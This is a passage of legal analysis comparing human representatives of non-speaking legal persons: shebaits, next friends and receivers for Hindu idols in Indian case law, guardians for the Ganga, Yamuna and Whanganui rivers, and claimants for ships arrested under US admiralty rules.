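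Because the shebait also promised to repay personally, the lender can demand the whole sum from the shebait first. In *Niladri Sahu*, Lord Atkinson ordered the head of a monastery to pay first. If he did not, a receiver would collect the endowment's rents and put the head's share towards the debt, after deducting an allowance for his maintenance. The order was narrower than Lord Atkinson's reasoning, which also allowed the debt to be paid from the endowment's profits. A shebait who repaid the 700,000 personally could presumably claim it back from the idol's income.

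Collecting from income is slow. If the idol's land brings in 200,000 rupees a year and the shebait's share is a quarter, as in the Mullick family's deed, 150,000 a year is left for the idol. A careless lender would need nearly five years to recover 700,000 from that, and over nine if a court reserved half of it for worship. Recovering the other 300,000 from the shebait's 50,000 a year would take six years, or longer if part of that share were set aside for the shebait's maintenance.

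### Who can sue

An idol can be a party to a lawsuit, but the Privy Council said in *Jagadindra Nath Roy v Hemanta Kumari Debi* (1904) that the right to sue for the idol's property belongs to the shebait. The Calcutta High Court (1916) explained that the right to bring any suit the property requires comes with possession and management, which belong to the shebait. In that case a shebait had sued for unpaid rent and lost on appeal because the idol was not a party. The High Court held that the shebait could sue without making the idol a party. One of the judges in *Administrator-general Of Bengal And Another v. Balkissen Misser And Others* thought that a suit in the idol's own name would be equally acceptable.

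In *Tarit Bhusan Rai And Anr. vs Sri Sri Iswar Sridhar Salagram Shila* (1941), Justice Nasim Ali offered a way to reconcile an idol's ownership of land with somebody else's ownership of the right to defend it. A man named Jogesh had mortgaged land that belonged to his family's idol, and the lenders were about to have it sold. His daughter Anupama sued in the idol's name to stop the sale, but she repeatedly asked for adjournments until the judge dismissed the case. In 1936 one of the shebaits sued again for the idol, and the lenders objected that the idol had already had its chance in the first suit.

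Nasim Ali reasoned that the idol has the power to sue but cannot physically use it, so the shebait uses it on the idol's behalf, as a guardian does for a child. Anupama was only a worshipper. Worshippers can sue to protect their own right to worship, but in his view they cannot use the idol's power, so her failure did not count against the idol. Other judges have been more willing to let worshippers sue for an idol when the shebait is at fault.

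His explanation is better than the bare statement that the right belongs to the shebait, because it shows that a judgment against one shebait binds the next since both exercise the same power. He also warned against taking the comparison with children too far. Indian law extends the time limits for lawsuits when the claimant is a child, but not when it is an idol. A shebait who waits too long can therefore lose the idol's land, even though the idol could never have sued on its own.

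### Managers without an appointment

Someone may have run a temple for years without a valid appointment, because the founder's family has died out or the deed is missing or invalid. Lawyers call this person a *de facto* shebait (a manager in fact), and courts allow the person to sue for the idol. The Allahabad judges in *Behari Lal* cited a 1935 Privy Council decision that let the acting head of a monastery bring a case, and Nasim Ali likewise thought that a *de facto* shebait could use the idol's power to sue. Without this rule, a trespasser could keep an idol's land by finding a flaw in the manager's appointment. However, the manager must claim the property for the idol, not personally. In a 1929 case, a man who said he was the temple's manager turned out to be its tenant, and the judge refused to let him represent the idol.

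In the Ayodhya case, the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, claimed to be the shebait of the god Ram at the disputed site because it had long managed the worship there. According to the International Business Times' *Ayodhya verdict*, the Supreme Court of India held that a de facto shebait must show long, uninterrupted and exclusive possession and management of the property, and that a single or stray act of management was not enough. The court rejected the order's claim, but told the government to give it a suitable role in managing the site.

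That standard makes sense for an organisation that wants lasting control of a temple, but it would be too strict for a caretaker who has looked after a small shrine for a year and only wants a court to remove a squatter. If the caretaker could not sue, the idol might have nobody to act for it.

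## What happens when a shebait's interests conflict with the idol's

The right to sue for an idol normally belongs to its shebait, but a shebait who has sold the idol's land too cheaply is unlikely to sue to recover it. Indian judges have therefore had to decide who else can act for the idol. They have allowed next friends to sue and have appointed new managers and receivers. State governments have also sought control of some temples. Several of these substitutes also had conflicts of interest.

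### The idol's "will" in the Mullick case

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy resident of Calcutta, consecrated a family idol in his house some years before he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son, Jadulal, dedicated a new shrine to it between two family houses. Jadulal's deed barred his heirs from moving the idol unless they first gave it another shrine of at least equal value. After Jadulal died, an arbitrator awarded the two houses to two of his three sons and gave the third, Pramatha, money to build a home elsewhere. A later scheme put each brother in charge of the worship for a year at a time.

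Pramatha took the idol home for his year in 1911 and again in 1914. When his turn came in 1917, his brother Pradyumna, who had recently come of age, objected that the deed forbade the move, and the third brother agreed. Each side wanted the idol close to its own home.

The case reached the Privy Council after two courts in Calcutta had disagreed. Pradyumna's side argued that the idol had been Jadulal's property. When pressed, a lawyer in the Calcutta appeal had said that Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr*, Lord Shaw (1925) rejected this argument because a custodian has no power to destroy or degrade an idol. He also rejected Pradyumna's reading of the deed, because Jadulal had given a building to the idol and the recipient of a building does not have to live in it. Lord Shaw concluded that "the will of the idol in regard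 to location must be respected", and that the shebait, as the idol's guardian, expresses this will.

It is hard to say what an idol's will could be, but Lord Shaw's phrase makes most sense as a description of a limited power. The shebait chooses where the idol lives, but the choice must be part of a proper administration of the worship and must leave the rest of the family able to worship reverently. Read literally, the phrase would refer to the will of a god, and the Supreme Court of India later held that no god is a person in law. If it meant whatever the current shebait decided, the will of the Mullicks' idol would have changed from living with Pramatha one year to living next door to his brothers the next.

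Someone must then check whether the shebait has respected those limits. Lord Shaw noticed that the brothers had argued only about their own rights, although the result might vitally affect the idol. The women of the family also had a right to worship, but they could not become managers and were not parties to the case. The Privy Council set aside both Calcutta decisions and directed the High Court to appoint a disinterested next friend for the idol, add the women as parties and draw up a scheme for the worship.

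A disinterested next friend knows no more about the idol's wishes than Pramatha did, but can raise questions that the brothers had no reason to raise, such as whether the women could easily reach the new shrine. In practice, the judge assesses the idol's interests, and the word "will" adds little to that assessment.

### Why a worshipper could sue in *Bishwanath*

In the Mullick case, others had started the lawsuit involving the idol. The Supreme Court of India later had to decide whether a worshipper could sue on an idol's behalf against the manager's wishes. The case was an appeal from *Behari Lal*, the dispute over the Kanpur house that an idol's manager, Jagan Prasad, had sold without legal necessity. Prasad did nothing to recover the house. In 1946 Yasodanandan, a worshipper who had helped him run the temple, sued both Prasad and the buyer in the idol's name.

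The buyer argued that only a shebait could represent the idol. In *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors*, Chief Justice Subba Rao (1967) accepted that this was the ordinary rule. But he thought that if only shebaits could sue, most improper sales would stand, because managers seldom admit their own defaults. The buyer might also have technical defences against Prasad, who had sold him the house. Courts in Patna and Orissa had said that worshippers should first have the shebait removed and then wait for a successor to sue. Subba Rao held that those courts were wrong, because this would take so long that the idol might suffer irreparable harm.

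Subba Rao compared the idol to a child whose guardian has abandoned it. A person interested in the idol's worship could then have an "ad hoc power of representation", which he called "a pragmatic, yet a legal solution". The comparison explains why someone must be able to step in, but not why that person should be a worshipper. On that point, he relied on an older decision that people who come to a temple only to worship have a deeper interest in it than its paid servants. Yasodanandan also knew how this temple was run.

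The buyer also objected, citing section 92 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs suits about breaches of trust in public charities and lists the orders a court can make, such as removing a trustee. Subba Rao held that the section did not apply because the list does not include recovering land from an outside buyer, and because the idol was enforcing its own private right as owner.

The trial judge's order therefore stood. The buyer owed the idol 1,400 rupees for past lost income, plus rent until the house was handed over, but the idol's side had to return the price of 10,000 rupees within two months. A next friend can win a case and still leave the idol owing a large sum, which somebody with access to its money must pay.

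### Nirmohi Akhara and the next friend at Ayodhya

In *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the Supreme Court of India had to choose between two parties that claimed to represent the god Ram at Ayodhya. Nirmohi Akhara, the religious order that claimed to be the deity's shebait, had sued in 1959 to regain management of what it said was a temple. In 1989 a worshipper, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, sued in the deity's name as next friend. The order objected that only a shebait could bring such a suit, and that Agarwal had not accused it of any mismanagement.

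The lawyer for the Muslim plaintiffs supported the order on this point. He also argued that the order's own suit had been filed too late, which would have left the deity without any valid suit. The deity's opponents had good reason to prefer the order as its representative, because the order could no longer win.

During the hearing, the judges asked the order's lawyer whether the order was acting against the deity by attacking the deity's suit. He offered to drop the objection if the deity's side recognised the order as shebait. The judges called this untenable. It would have made the deity's access to the court depend on a bargain about the order's own status as shebait.

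The order had no deed appointing it, so it had to prove that it had in fact managed the idol. Its evidence was poor. One witness could not remember the agreements he relied on, and another testified that there was no harm in lying to recover a religious place. The order also changed its account of Raghubar Das, who had sued unsuccessfully in 1885 to build a temple at the site. It claimed him as its head to prove a long history of management, but denied knowing about his suit when his defeat might have counted against it. The judges found that members of the order had been present and helped pilgrims, but had not managed the idol. Since there was no shebait, a worshipper could sue for the deity.

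The judgment also holds that a lawfully appointed shebait normally has the exclusive right to sue for an idol. If the shebait's action or inaction is negligent or hostile to the idol's interests, any person interested in the endowment may sue as the idol's next friend. If another party contests the next friend's good faith, the court must decide whether the next friend is fit to represent the idol. Had Nirmohi Akhara been the shebait and done nothing against the deity's interests, the next friend's suit would have failed.

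Earlier judges had disagreed about whether worshippers should sue in the idol's name. In a 1966 case, the managers of a temple had made a settlement declaring the temple's property to be their own. Worshippers sued in their own names, and the Supreme Court let them seek a declaration that the settlement did not bind the temple. A worshipper who sues personally usually cannot recover the land, but in 1941 Justice Pal, one of the judges in the *Tarit Bhusan* case, had still preferred personal suits because an idol is bound by the result when somebody sues in its name.

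Anupama had given him reason to worry. Her repeated adjournments had ended the first suit in that case. According to extracts published by TaxTMI, she once said that her husband was ill, and the judge noted that her husband was in court that day.

The Ayodhya judges accepted that even a sincere worshipper who sues for the deity might run out of money and lose, and that the deity would be bound by the result. They still allowed worshippers to sue in the deity's name, because a declaration alone would not return the idol's land. A worshipper who sues this way, known as a next friend, cannot take possession of the land, so the court may have to arrange for someone else to manage it.

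### How courts test a next friend's good faith

Justice Pal would have let a next friend act only after a court had appointed them. CaseMine's *The Doctrine of "Next Friend" in Indian Jurisprudence* describes a long disagreement over this requirement. Several Calcutta judges favoured prior appointment, while the Allahabad High Court held in 1985 that a judge who lets the suit go ahead is deemed to have accepted the next friend.

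In the Ayodhya judgment, the Supreme Court of India held that requiring a court to appoint the idol's next friend in every case would be too burdensome, and observed that worshippers are often the first to notice a shebait's misconduct. A judge must examine the next friend's intentions and abilities if another party contests them, and may do so even if no one does.

Much depends on how readily judges use that second power. The people most likely to come forward include the shebait's relatives and people who hope to become shebait. CaseMine cites a 1955 case in which the wife of one shebait acted as next friend. A prospective shebait may know the endowment well, but also gains if the present one loses office. In the 1966 case, the Supreme Court said that when a shebait denies the idol's ownership, the idol should preferably sue through a disinterested person nominated by the court.

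The Ayodhya judges did not apply their own test very strictly. In 1989 Mohammad Hashim, a defendant, objected that Agarwal had not stated that he had no interest adverse to the deity's. The judges answered that an allegation without evidence did not amount to a contest, and that they did not need to investigate because courts had already approved the next friends. Agarwal died in 2002, and his successor, T. P. Verma, fell ill. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed Triloki Nath Pande to take over on condition that Verma promised to accept liability for the costs so far.

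But according to the 2010 order, the judges did not need to review the High Court's earlier refusal to allow the change, because the other side did not object to it. The 2019 judgment treats that order as proof that the court had considered Pande's fitness, which seems generous. An idol cannot produce evidence against its own next friend, so a challenge will usually come from an opponent who wants the suit to fail. Judges have reason to distrust such a challenge, even though it may be the only one they hear.

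### Whether time limits run against a deity

Idols do not get the extra time to sue that children get. If they did, that time would never run out, because an idol never becomes an adult, and nobody who held former temple land could be sure of keeping it. The Rajasthan High Court has called an idol a minor in perpetuity, but according to CaseMine, the Ayodhya judgment confirmed that an idol is not exempt from time limits.

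The shebait's age can matter, however. The 1904 *Jagadindra* case held that the right to sue belonged to the shebait, who had been a child when other people took the idol's land. He got extra time to sue because of his own age, and the idol benefited.

In the Ayodhya dispute, Nirmohi Akhara had six years to bring its claim. By its own account, that period began in January 1950, when a receiver took charge of the site, so its suit of December 1959 was nearly four years late. The deity's suit was filed thirty years later, but the Supreme Court of India held that it was in time. The deity had not been a party to the earlier suits, and its side feared that the leading parties were pursuing their own interests without protecting the deity's. The Court found that the course of the litigation had justified this fear.

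A conflict of interest between a deity and those who claim to act for it can therefore help to excuse a very late suit. This protects the deity from losing its claim while others fight over who controls it. But it is hard on defendants, who cannot easily tell when such a fear arose or when they are safe from suit. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the principle that the same time limits apply to idols as to everyone else.

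### Removing a shebait

A successful suit in the idol's name may recover a house that the manager sold, but the manager may remain in office. Courts deal with the manager through other procedures.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal suit | A worshipper | Declare that a transaction does not bind the idol, or restore access to the temple |
| Suit in the idol's name | A next friend, if the shebait is absent, negligent or hostile | Return property to the idol |
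| Section 92 suit | The Advocate General (the state's chief lawyer), or at least two interested people with the court's permission | Remove and replace the manager, order accounts, or set rules for running the endowment |
| Appointment of a receiver | Usually a party to a pending suit | Put the property under temporary management |

Section 92 covers only public endowments, so it would not have helped the Mullicks, whose idol belonged to a family. Under it, an appointed shebait can be removed only for misconduct. A *de facto* shebait is easier to replace, because anyone entitled to use section 92 can ask the court to fill the vacancy.

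Someone must be willing to start the procedure. In a case reported in 1956, the Supreme Court let a man whose title was doubtful keep managing a religious institution because someone had to protect its property. The judges called this a stopgap and sent their judgment to the Advocate General of Uttar Pradesh so he could consider a section 92 suit.

A court can also limit a conflict of interest without removing anybody. The High Court's scheme for the Kali temple at Kalighat, in Calcutta, provided for a board of eighteen, including twelve shebaits. In a judgment reported in 1962, the Supreme Court reduced the board to eleven, with five shebaits and a majority of other Hindus, so the shebaits still helped run the temple but could no longer outvote everyone else. This seems a sensible compromise where a family knows the temple well but also lives off its income, though it would be too elaborate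 for a small shrine.

### Receivers at the temples of Mathura

A receiver is supposed to look after property while a court decides who should have it. Under Order XL of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may appoint one when it is "just and convenient" and let the receiver collect income and bring lawsuits. Some receiverships have lasted for decades in Mathura, a district of Uttar Pradesh that many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Krishna.

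One case concerned the Giriraj temple at Govardhan. In 1999 two factions of the society that ran the temple each claimed to have won an election, and one of them sued. In July 2021 the trial judge appointed a lawyer for the plaintiff as receiver. The Allahabad High Court cancelled the appointment with the parties' consent. In March 2023 the trial judge appointed a committee of seven, three of them lawyers. Devendra Kumar Sharma, who had been refused a place on the committee because of his government job, complained to the High Court.

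In *Ishwar Chanda Sharma Versus Devendra Kumar Sharma & Ors*, Justice Sharma (2025) quotes what the High Court said in August 2024. The suit was 25 years old, and the court had heard only the plaintiff's evidence. The district judge had listed 197 pending suits about temples, the oldest from 1923. Receivers, mostly practising local lawyers, ran eight well-known temples. At one temple, the parties had settled their dispute in 1924, but a receiver was in charge a century later because of a further application in the same case.

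The High Court blamed the receivers' incentives, saying that "the interest of Receiver lies in keeping the litigation pending", because the receiver controls the temple until the case ends. A shebait, by contrast, may be tempted by a particular sale or loan. The court called receiverships a status symbol in Mathura and wanted the temples "freed from the clutches of practising advocates".

A member of the cancelled committee appealed to the Supreme Court. He argued that no rule bars lawyers from being receivers, that their training is useful in a temple with many lawsuits, and that nobody had proved the accusation about their motives. The last point has some force, because long delays do not prove that receivers caused them, and the High Court also criticised the trial judges for failing to move the cases along. Still, a lawyer who acts for one side should not manage the property in dispute,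 and it took a further court order to end one such appointment.

In May 2025 Justice Sharma told the trial judge to choose a receiver with administrative experience and a suitable religious background, preferably from the Vaishnav tradition, whose followers worship Krishna and other forms of the god Vishnu. Such a person might well understand the temple better than a lawyer would, but religious insiders can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2024 the trial judge had appointed a caretaker from the temple's hereditary community. Devendra Kumar Sharma told the Supreme Court that this caretaker was the son of an official in a rival faction, and proposed himself or a fellow litigant instead. The two litigants also said that more than 400 families in their community relied on the temple for pensions, scholarships and other benefits.

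Requiring receivers to have a religious qualification does little about their reason to prolong a case. Fixed terms, regular accounts and a deadline for deciding the underlying suit would address it more directly. The High Court asked the trial judge to speed up the suit, but neither court set a date for a decision.

### State control and the Banke Bihari temple

The government of Uttar Pradesh joined the same appeal to seek permission to appoint administrators for the eight temples and to spend money belonging to the deity of the Banke Bihari temple in Vrindavan. That temple covers about 1,200 square feet and receives some 50,000 visitors on an ordinary day. Two worshippers died in a crush there in August 2022. A junior civil judge had managed the temple since 2016, because the committee meant to run it under a 1939 court scheme no longer functioned. This arrangement is also awkward, because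 anyone with a complaint about the manager has to complain to the courts about a judge.

The government planned to buy five acres around the temple for waiting areas, toilets and parking. It offered to spend more than 5 billion rupees on construction but wanted the deity to pay for the land. In November 2023 the High Court approved the plan but did not let the government use the deity's money. It said the deity's 2.6 billion rupees in the bank should remain untouched because the court had not yet decided what rights the government and the temple's hereditary priests had against each other. It said the government could use its own funds for public safety.

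Justice Sharma reversed that part of the decision in May 2025. He let the government buy the land with the deity's money, on condition that the land was put in the name of the deity or its trust.

A careful shebait might have made the same purchase, since a temple where people die in crowds needs more space. The condition also meant that the deity would receive land for its money. But the government has its own duty to keep crowds safe and saves money if the deity pays part of the cost, so it was not a neutral judge of what the deity could afford. Sharma sets out arguments from the government and from the people fighting over the Giriraj temple, but none from Banke Bihari's priests or from a next friend for its deity. The Mullick dispute was only about which house the idol should be kept in, yet the Privy Council sent it back to Calcutta partly because the idol had no independent representative.

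In August 2025 a different bench of the Supreme Court withdrew the permission and put the temple under an interim committee led by a retired High Court judge.

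## Rivers given human guardians by courts and statutes

On 20 March 2017 two judges of the High Court in Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state of India, declared the rivers Ganga and Yamuna legal persons. They relied on the cases about Hindu idols and named three officials to act for the rivers, as a shebait acts for an idol. On the same day, a statute that made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person received royal assent. The Supreme Court of India suspended the Indian declaration within four months, but the New Zealand statute is still in force.

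### How the High Court got from idols to rivers

The Indian case, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, began as a complaint about official inaction. A 2000 statute provided for a Ganga Management Board with members from Uttarakhand and neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, but nobody had set it up. In December 2016 the judges gave the central government three months to do so. They also banned mining in the riverbed and told officials to evict two occupiers of government land. By March the occupiers were still there, and a central government official reported that neither state was cooperating in setting up the board. Justice Rajiv Sharma called this "a sign of non-governance" in his judgment, which is reproduced in Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person* (2017).

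He then quoted at length from judgments about idols and the Sikh scripture, and took from them the principle that courts recognise new legal persons when the needs and faith of society call for it. Hindus worship both rivers, and he thought the rivers were in danger of disappearing, so he concluded that the court should recognise them as persons.

One of the quoted passages, from *R.J. Deities*, gives this step some support. In it, the Supreme Court distinguished man-made images, which need consecration, from "self-revealed" images, which are products of nature that worshippers discover. A sacred river is arguably self-revealed too, so it may not matter that no priest consecrated the Ganga.

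More importantly, nobody had given the Ganga any property. Judges treated idols as persons because donors had dedicated land to them and the land needed an owner. The High Court instead wanted to protect the rivers from harm, and it did not transfer the riverbed or any money to them. Yet it gave them all the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person", far more than an idol has. Two years later, the Supreme Court refused to treat the land at Ayodhya as a person, which suggests that it might not accept a riverbed as one either.

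The judges named three officials to act "in loco parentis" (in the place of a parent) as the rivers' "human face": the director of Namami Gange, the central government's programme to clean the Ganga; Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary, the state's most senior civil servant; and its Advocate General, the state's chief lawyer. The Advocate General was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings.

These were odd choices, because the judges had just criticised Uttarakhand's government for neglecting the Ganga, and two of the three guardians worked for that government. If the river had sued the state for allowing pollution, the Advocate General would have had a duty to both sides. The Privy Council had wanted the Mullick idol's next friend to be disinterested, and neither official was. The Uttarakhand judges did not explain what should happen if the guardians disagreed or had a conflict of interest.

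Ten days later the same court also declared glaciers, lakes, forests, meadows and the air to be legal persons, according to Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature*. This time the guardians included legal advisers and academics as well as officials, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

### The state's appeal

Uttarakhand's government appealed the ruling on the two rivers to the Supreme Court. It asked whether flood victims could sue the Chief Secretary for damages, and whether the state would then have to pay, as HuffPost India (2017) reported. These questions followed from the High Court's wording, which gave the rivers all the liabilities of a living person, presumably including liability to pay compensation.

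If the rules on a shebait's debts applied, the Chief Secretary would have been personally liable only if at fault, for example for ignoring a dangerous embankment, and most floods involve no such fault. But the Ganga, unlike most idols, had no estate, so a flood victim who won a case against the river could have collected nothing unless the state paid. The officials' fear was probably exaggerated, but the judges had given them no immunity, insurance or fund.

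The state's other objection was that both rivers also flow through other states. Bar and Bench reported that the High Court had not taken this into account. An official in Uttarakhand cannot order a city in Uttar Pradesh to treat its sewage. The campaigner Gopal Krishna rejected the objection in Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017). He argued that a dispute about jurisdiction does not take away a river's legal personhood, and that by the same logic India could not have declared the Ganga its national river, because Nepal and Bangladesh share it.

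Krishna is right that an entity can be a person in places where its guardian has no authority, just as a company still exists when its director crosses a border. But the guardians were supposed to preserve the whole river, and personhood gave them no power over the governments and factories downstream. They could have sued in other states' courts, if those courts accepted the declaration. The central government's official was better placed to act across state borders than the other two guardians, though the central government had failed to get two states to nominate members to a board.

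On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court issued a one-sentence order staying the High Court's order, which suspended it while the appeal was pending. Krishna notes that the judges heard the state's lawyer without opposing counsel present. He also complains that newspapers reported the stay as a ruling that the rivers are not living entities, although the Supreme Court had not decided that question. The appeal still appears to be undecided, so the declaration has had no legal effect for more than nine years.

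The guardians' own government had therefore come to oppose the rivers' personhood out of fear of liability. A shebait who finds the office too risky can give it up, but these officials were guardians because of their government jobs, and their government's surest way to remove the risk was to have the rivers' status cancelled.

### Te Pou Tupua, the human face of the Whanganui River

The New Zealand statute settled a long-standing grievance of Māori tribes, or *iwi*, along the Whanganui over how the Crown (the New Zealand state) took control of the river. According to New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the tribes' claims covered the removal of minerals and traditional structures, and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power. In 2014, the Crown and Whanganui Iwi signed a settlement that includes the deed *Ruruku Whakatupua*.

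New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. An office called Te Pou Tupua must exercise the river's rights and perform its duties. Some proposals for AI guardians take this office as a model.

Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua together. The iwi with interests in the Whanganui River nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment now nominates the other for the Crown. The iwi and the Crown then jointly appoint both for three years. Under the deed, the pair must act by agreement, in the river's interests and "for no other purpose", so the Crown's nominee does not represent the Crown. Scoop's *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (2017) announced the first holders, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira.

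Neither side can remove a member without the other's agreement. This protects members who annoy the government, but also members who do the job badly and whom only one side wants to replace. Since 2022, members whose terms have expired stay in office until the two sides reappoint or replace them, so a disagreement could keep a member there for years. The Act does not appear to allow an Indian-style next friend, because only Te Pou Tupua may exercise the river's rights. Its main checks on the office are an annual report to Parliament and an audit.

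The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, which nobody can sell or mortgage, but it does not own the water. A company that wants to take, dam or divert water does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent, though it may need consent to use the riverbed. Existing permits remain valid. The iwi had complained about the diversion of the headwaters, but the river's representatives cannot stop it by refusing permission.

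Section 63 guards against a representative who concedes too much. Under New Zealand's planning law, an authority deciding on a project normally disregards its effects on anyone who has consented to it in writing. Section 63 requires the authority to consider harm to the Whanganui even if Te Pou Tupua consents. Indian law has no such safeguard when a shebait agrees to a bad bargain.

### Money and liability

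The Crown agreed to pay Te Pou Tupua NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards its running costs, including any fees for its two members. It also put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health. Te Pou Tupua must distribute that sum as competitive grants, which government departments cannot apply for. It may spend the fund's investment income, but not the original NZ$30 million, on its own costs. The two sides set the members' fees, so unlike a shebait with a share of the rents, the members gain nothing personally from exploiting the river.

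The Act addresses the risk that worried officials in Uttarakhand. The members of Te Pou Tupua are not personally liable for what they do in office if they act in good faith and within their powers. The office is responsible for the river's liabilities, with several exceptions. As owner of the former Crown riverbed, the river is not liable for contamination from when the Crown held the land, for structures and authorised activities that were already there, or for public access and navigation. The Crown keeps any liability it already had for the old contamination, structures and activities.

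Floods are not on the list of exceptions. If Te Pou Tupua faced a large claim over the riverbed and could not pay, it would have to notify the government and the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi. They could agree to help but would not have to. It is unclear whether a successful claimant could be paid from the NZ$30 million set aside for grants. The Act therefore protects the two representatives much better than it protects people whom the river's management might injure.

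The Act also settles who pays tax, a question that reached the Supreme Court of India in the case of the Naskar family's deities. For tax purposes, the river and Te Pou Tupua count as one person, and their income is exempt unless Te Pou Tupua spends it on something outside the scheme.

### How the New Zealand arrangement has worked

The first matters to reach Te Pou Tupua were the removal of power lines across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge, according to the chairman of the iwi's trust, quoted in the NZ Herald. Both were modest, and neither put the office in serious conflict with the Crown or a large company.

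A separate group of up to 17 members writes the long-term strategy for the river. It includes appointees of iwi, councils and an electricity company, and people who represent conservation, tourism and farming. In 2024 an iwi leader, Tuaine, said the strategy existed but there was "no combined effort in implementation" (Te Ao Māori News, *Whanganui River iwi take next steps to restore Te Awa Tupua*, 2024). Tuaine told the Whanganui Chronicle that plenty of money was going into the catchment but was not tied to a single plan. This is unsurprising, because the Act requires public bodies to have "particular regard" to the strategy but lets them decide whether to adopt it.

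Simon's more basic criticism, in *The limits of legal personhood* (2026), is that the river becomes a legal subject only through state-approved human proxies, and that the Crown welcomes Māori ideas about the river but keeps the final decisions for itself. He would rather see authority returned to Māori.

The rules on water support him, since public authorities still decide who may take or divert it. His point about proxies is a less persuasive objection to this office, because any legal person that cannot speak needs a human proxy, and here iwi choose one of the two people and the other needs their agreement. But he is right that appointing a guardian does not settle who governs the river.

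These judgments, from participants and a critic, show that the office has survived and had work to do, and that its own representatives have not asked a court to abolish it. They do not establish whether the water is cleaner than it would otherwise have been.

### Design, politics and history

| | Ganga and Yamuna | Whanganui |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A court order that the state opposed | A statute that followed a negotiated settlement |
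| Representatives | Three officials, two of them from the state government | Two people whom iwi and the Crown appoint jointly |
| Property | None | Former Crown-owned parts of the riverbed |
| Funding | None | NZ$30 million, plus NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years |
| Representatives' personal liability | Not addressed | None for authorised acts in good faith |
| Territory | Several Indian states and neighbouring countries | One country |

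The High Court could have met the first of Uttarakhand's objections by drafting its order better. It could have limited the rivers' liabilities, protected guardians who acted in good faith and chosen guardians from outside the state government, which would have left the Chief Secretary with much less to fear.

Better drafting could not have solved the problem that the Ganga and Yamuna cross state borders. They would have needed an agreement among several state governments, two of which would not cooperate even over a board that a statute already required. The Whanganui lies within one country with a single national parliament, which could tell every relevant council and department to take the river's status into account.

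New Zealand's design was also partly a result of its politics. The Crown provided the land and money because it was settling claims against itself, and it had years to negotiate the details with people who cared about the river. The judges in Uttarakhand were improvising a remedy against governments that had ignored their earlier orders. They could easily name guardians, but would have found it much harder to create a fund of that size or make unwilling officials good guardians. Even a well-drafted order might have led to the same appeal.

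The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. New Zealand has since used a similar design for a mountain, Taranaki Maunga, whose representative body will also have Crown and iwi appointees, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Taranaki Regional Council's progress since 2019*. This suggests that the Crown and iwi found the Whanganui model acceptable, but it is a weak test because the political conditions were much the same. A river with a funded, independent guardian and a hostile government would be a stronger test.

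## How a ship is arrested, defended and sold

A creditor who sues a ship in an American court can force its sale, whereas the Ganga had nothing with which to pay a judgment. The Ganga did have official guardians, but no official like a shebait or Te Pou Tupua has a standing duty to defend the ship. The court waits for somebody with an interest in the ship to come forward, and if nobody does, the case goes ahead without a defence.

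Supplemental Rules C and E of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out the steps for arresting, defending and selling a ship. *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2009)* (2010), a reprint by the UK P&I Club, which insures shipowners, includes the time limits that took effect in December 2009.

### From an unpaid debt to an arrest

A creditor who wants to sue a ship normally needs a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the ship itself and usually survives its sale. The lien arises automatically, for example when an owner fails to pay the crew or when careless navigation damages another vessel. Nobody has to register it, so a buyer may not know that the ship carries one. Justia's *Rule C. In Rem Actions* allows an action in rem, meaning one against a thing, to enforce any maritime lien or where a federal statute provides for such an action, as the ship mortgage statute does for banks.

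The creditor first files a verified complaint, meaning one that someone has sworn is true. The complaint must describe the ship and state that the ship is in the court's district or will be there while the case is pending. A judge reads the complaint and orders the clerk to issue a warrant if the conditions for an action in rem appear to exist. Because a ship may leave port within hours, the creditor's lawyer can instead certify that there is no time for a judge's review, and the clerk then issues the warrant without it. The creditor has to justify the urgency if anyone later challenges the arrest.

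A US marshal then arrests the ship, which means seizing it by court order as security for the claim. The marshal or a private custodian looks after the ship. The creditor normally advances the cost of this and recovers it from the sale before other creditors receive anything.

Anyone who claims an interest in the ship is entitled to a prompt hearing, where the creditor must show why the arrest should continue. An owner who wins seldom recovers the cost of the delay, because American judges generally award damages for a wrongful arrest only if the creditor acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. A creditor with an honest but weak claim can therefore put a lot of pressure on an owner.

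### Who appears for the ship

The person who comes forward to defend the ship, called the claimant, must have a right to possess it or an ownership interest in it. The claimant must file a sworn statement describing that right or interest within 14 days of the arrest, unless the court allows more time. An agent or lawyer who files for the owner must state their authority to do so. The claimant must answer the complaint within 21 days of filing the statement.

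If a marshal arrests a ship on 1 March, for example, the owner must file the statement by 15 March. An owner who files on that day must answer by 5 April. If the owner does not obtain the ship's release within 14 days of the arrest, the creditor must promptly publish a notice of the arrest, with the deadlines for the statement and the answer, in a local newspaper that the court has chosen.

A claimant must have a personal stake in the outcome to defend a ship, whereas such a stake counts against an idol's next friend. The requirement makes sense for a ship, which has no worshippers to protect, because an owner who fears losing it will usually defend it well. But an owner with little reason to want the ship back will probably defend it less well.

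Rule E also lets the owner appear only to contest the claim against the ship, without submitting to the court's authority over other claims. A bank with a mortgage or a supplier with an unpaid bill joins the case as another plaintiff. In southern Florida, the local *Rule E. Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* sets out how such creditors present their claims while the ship is in the marshal's custody.

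### Release against security

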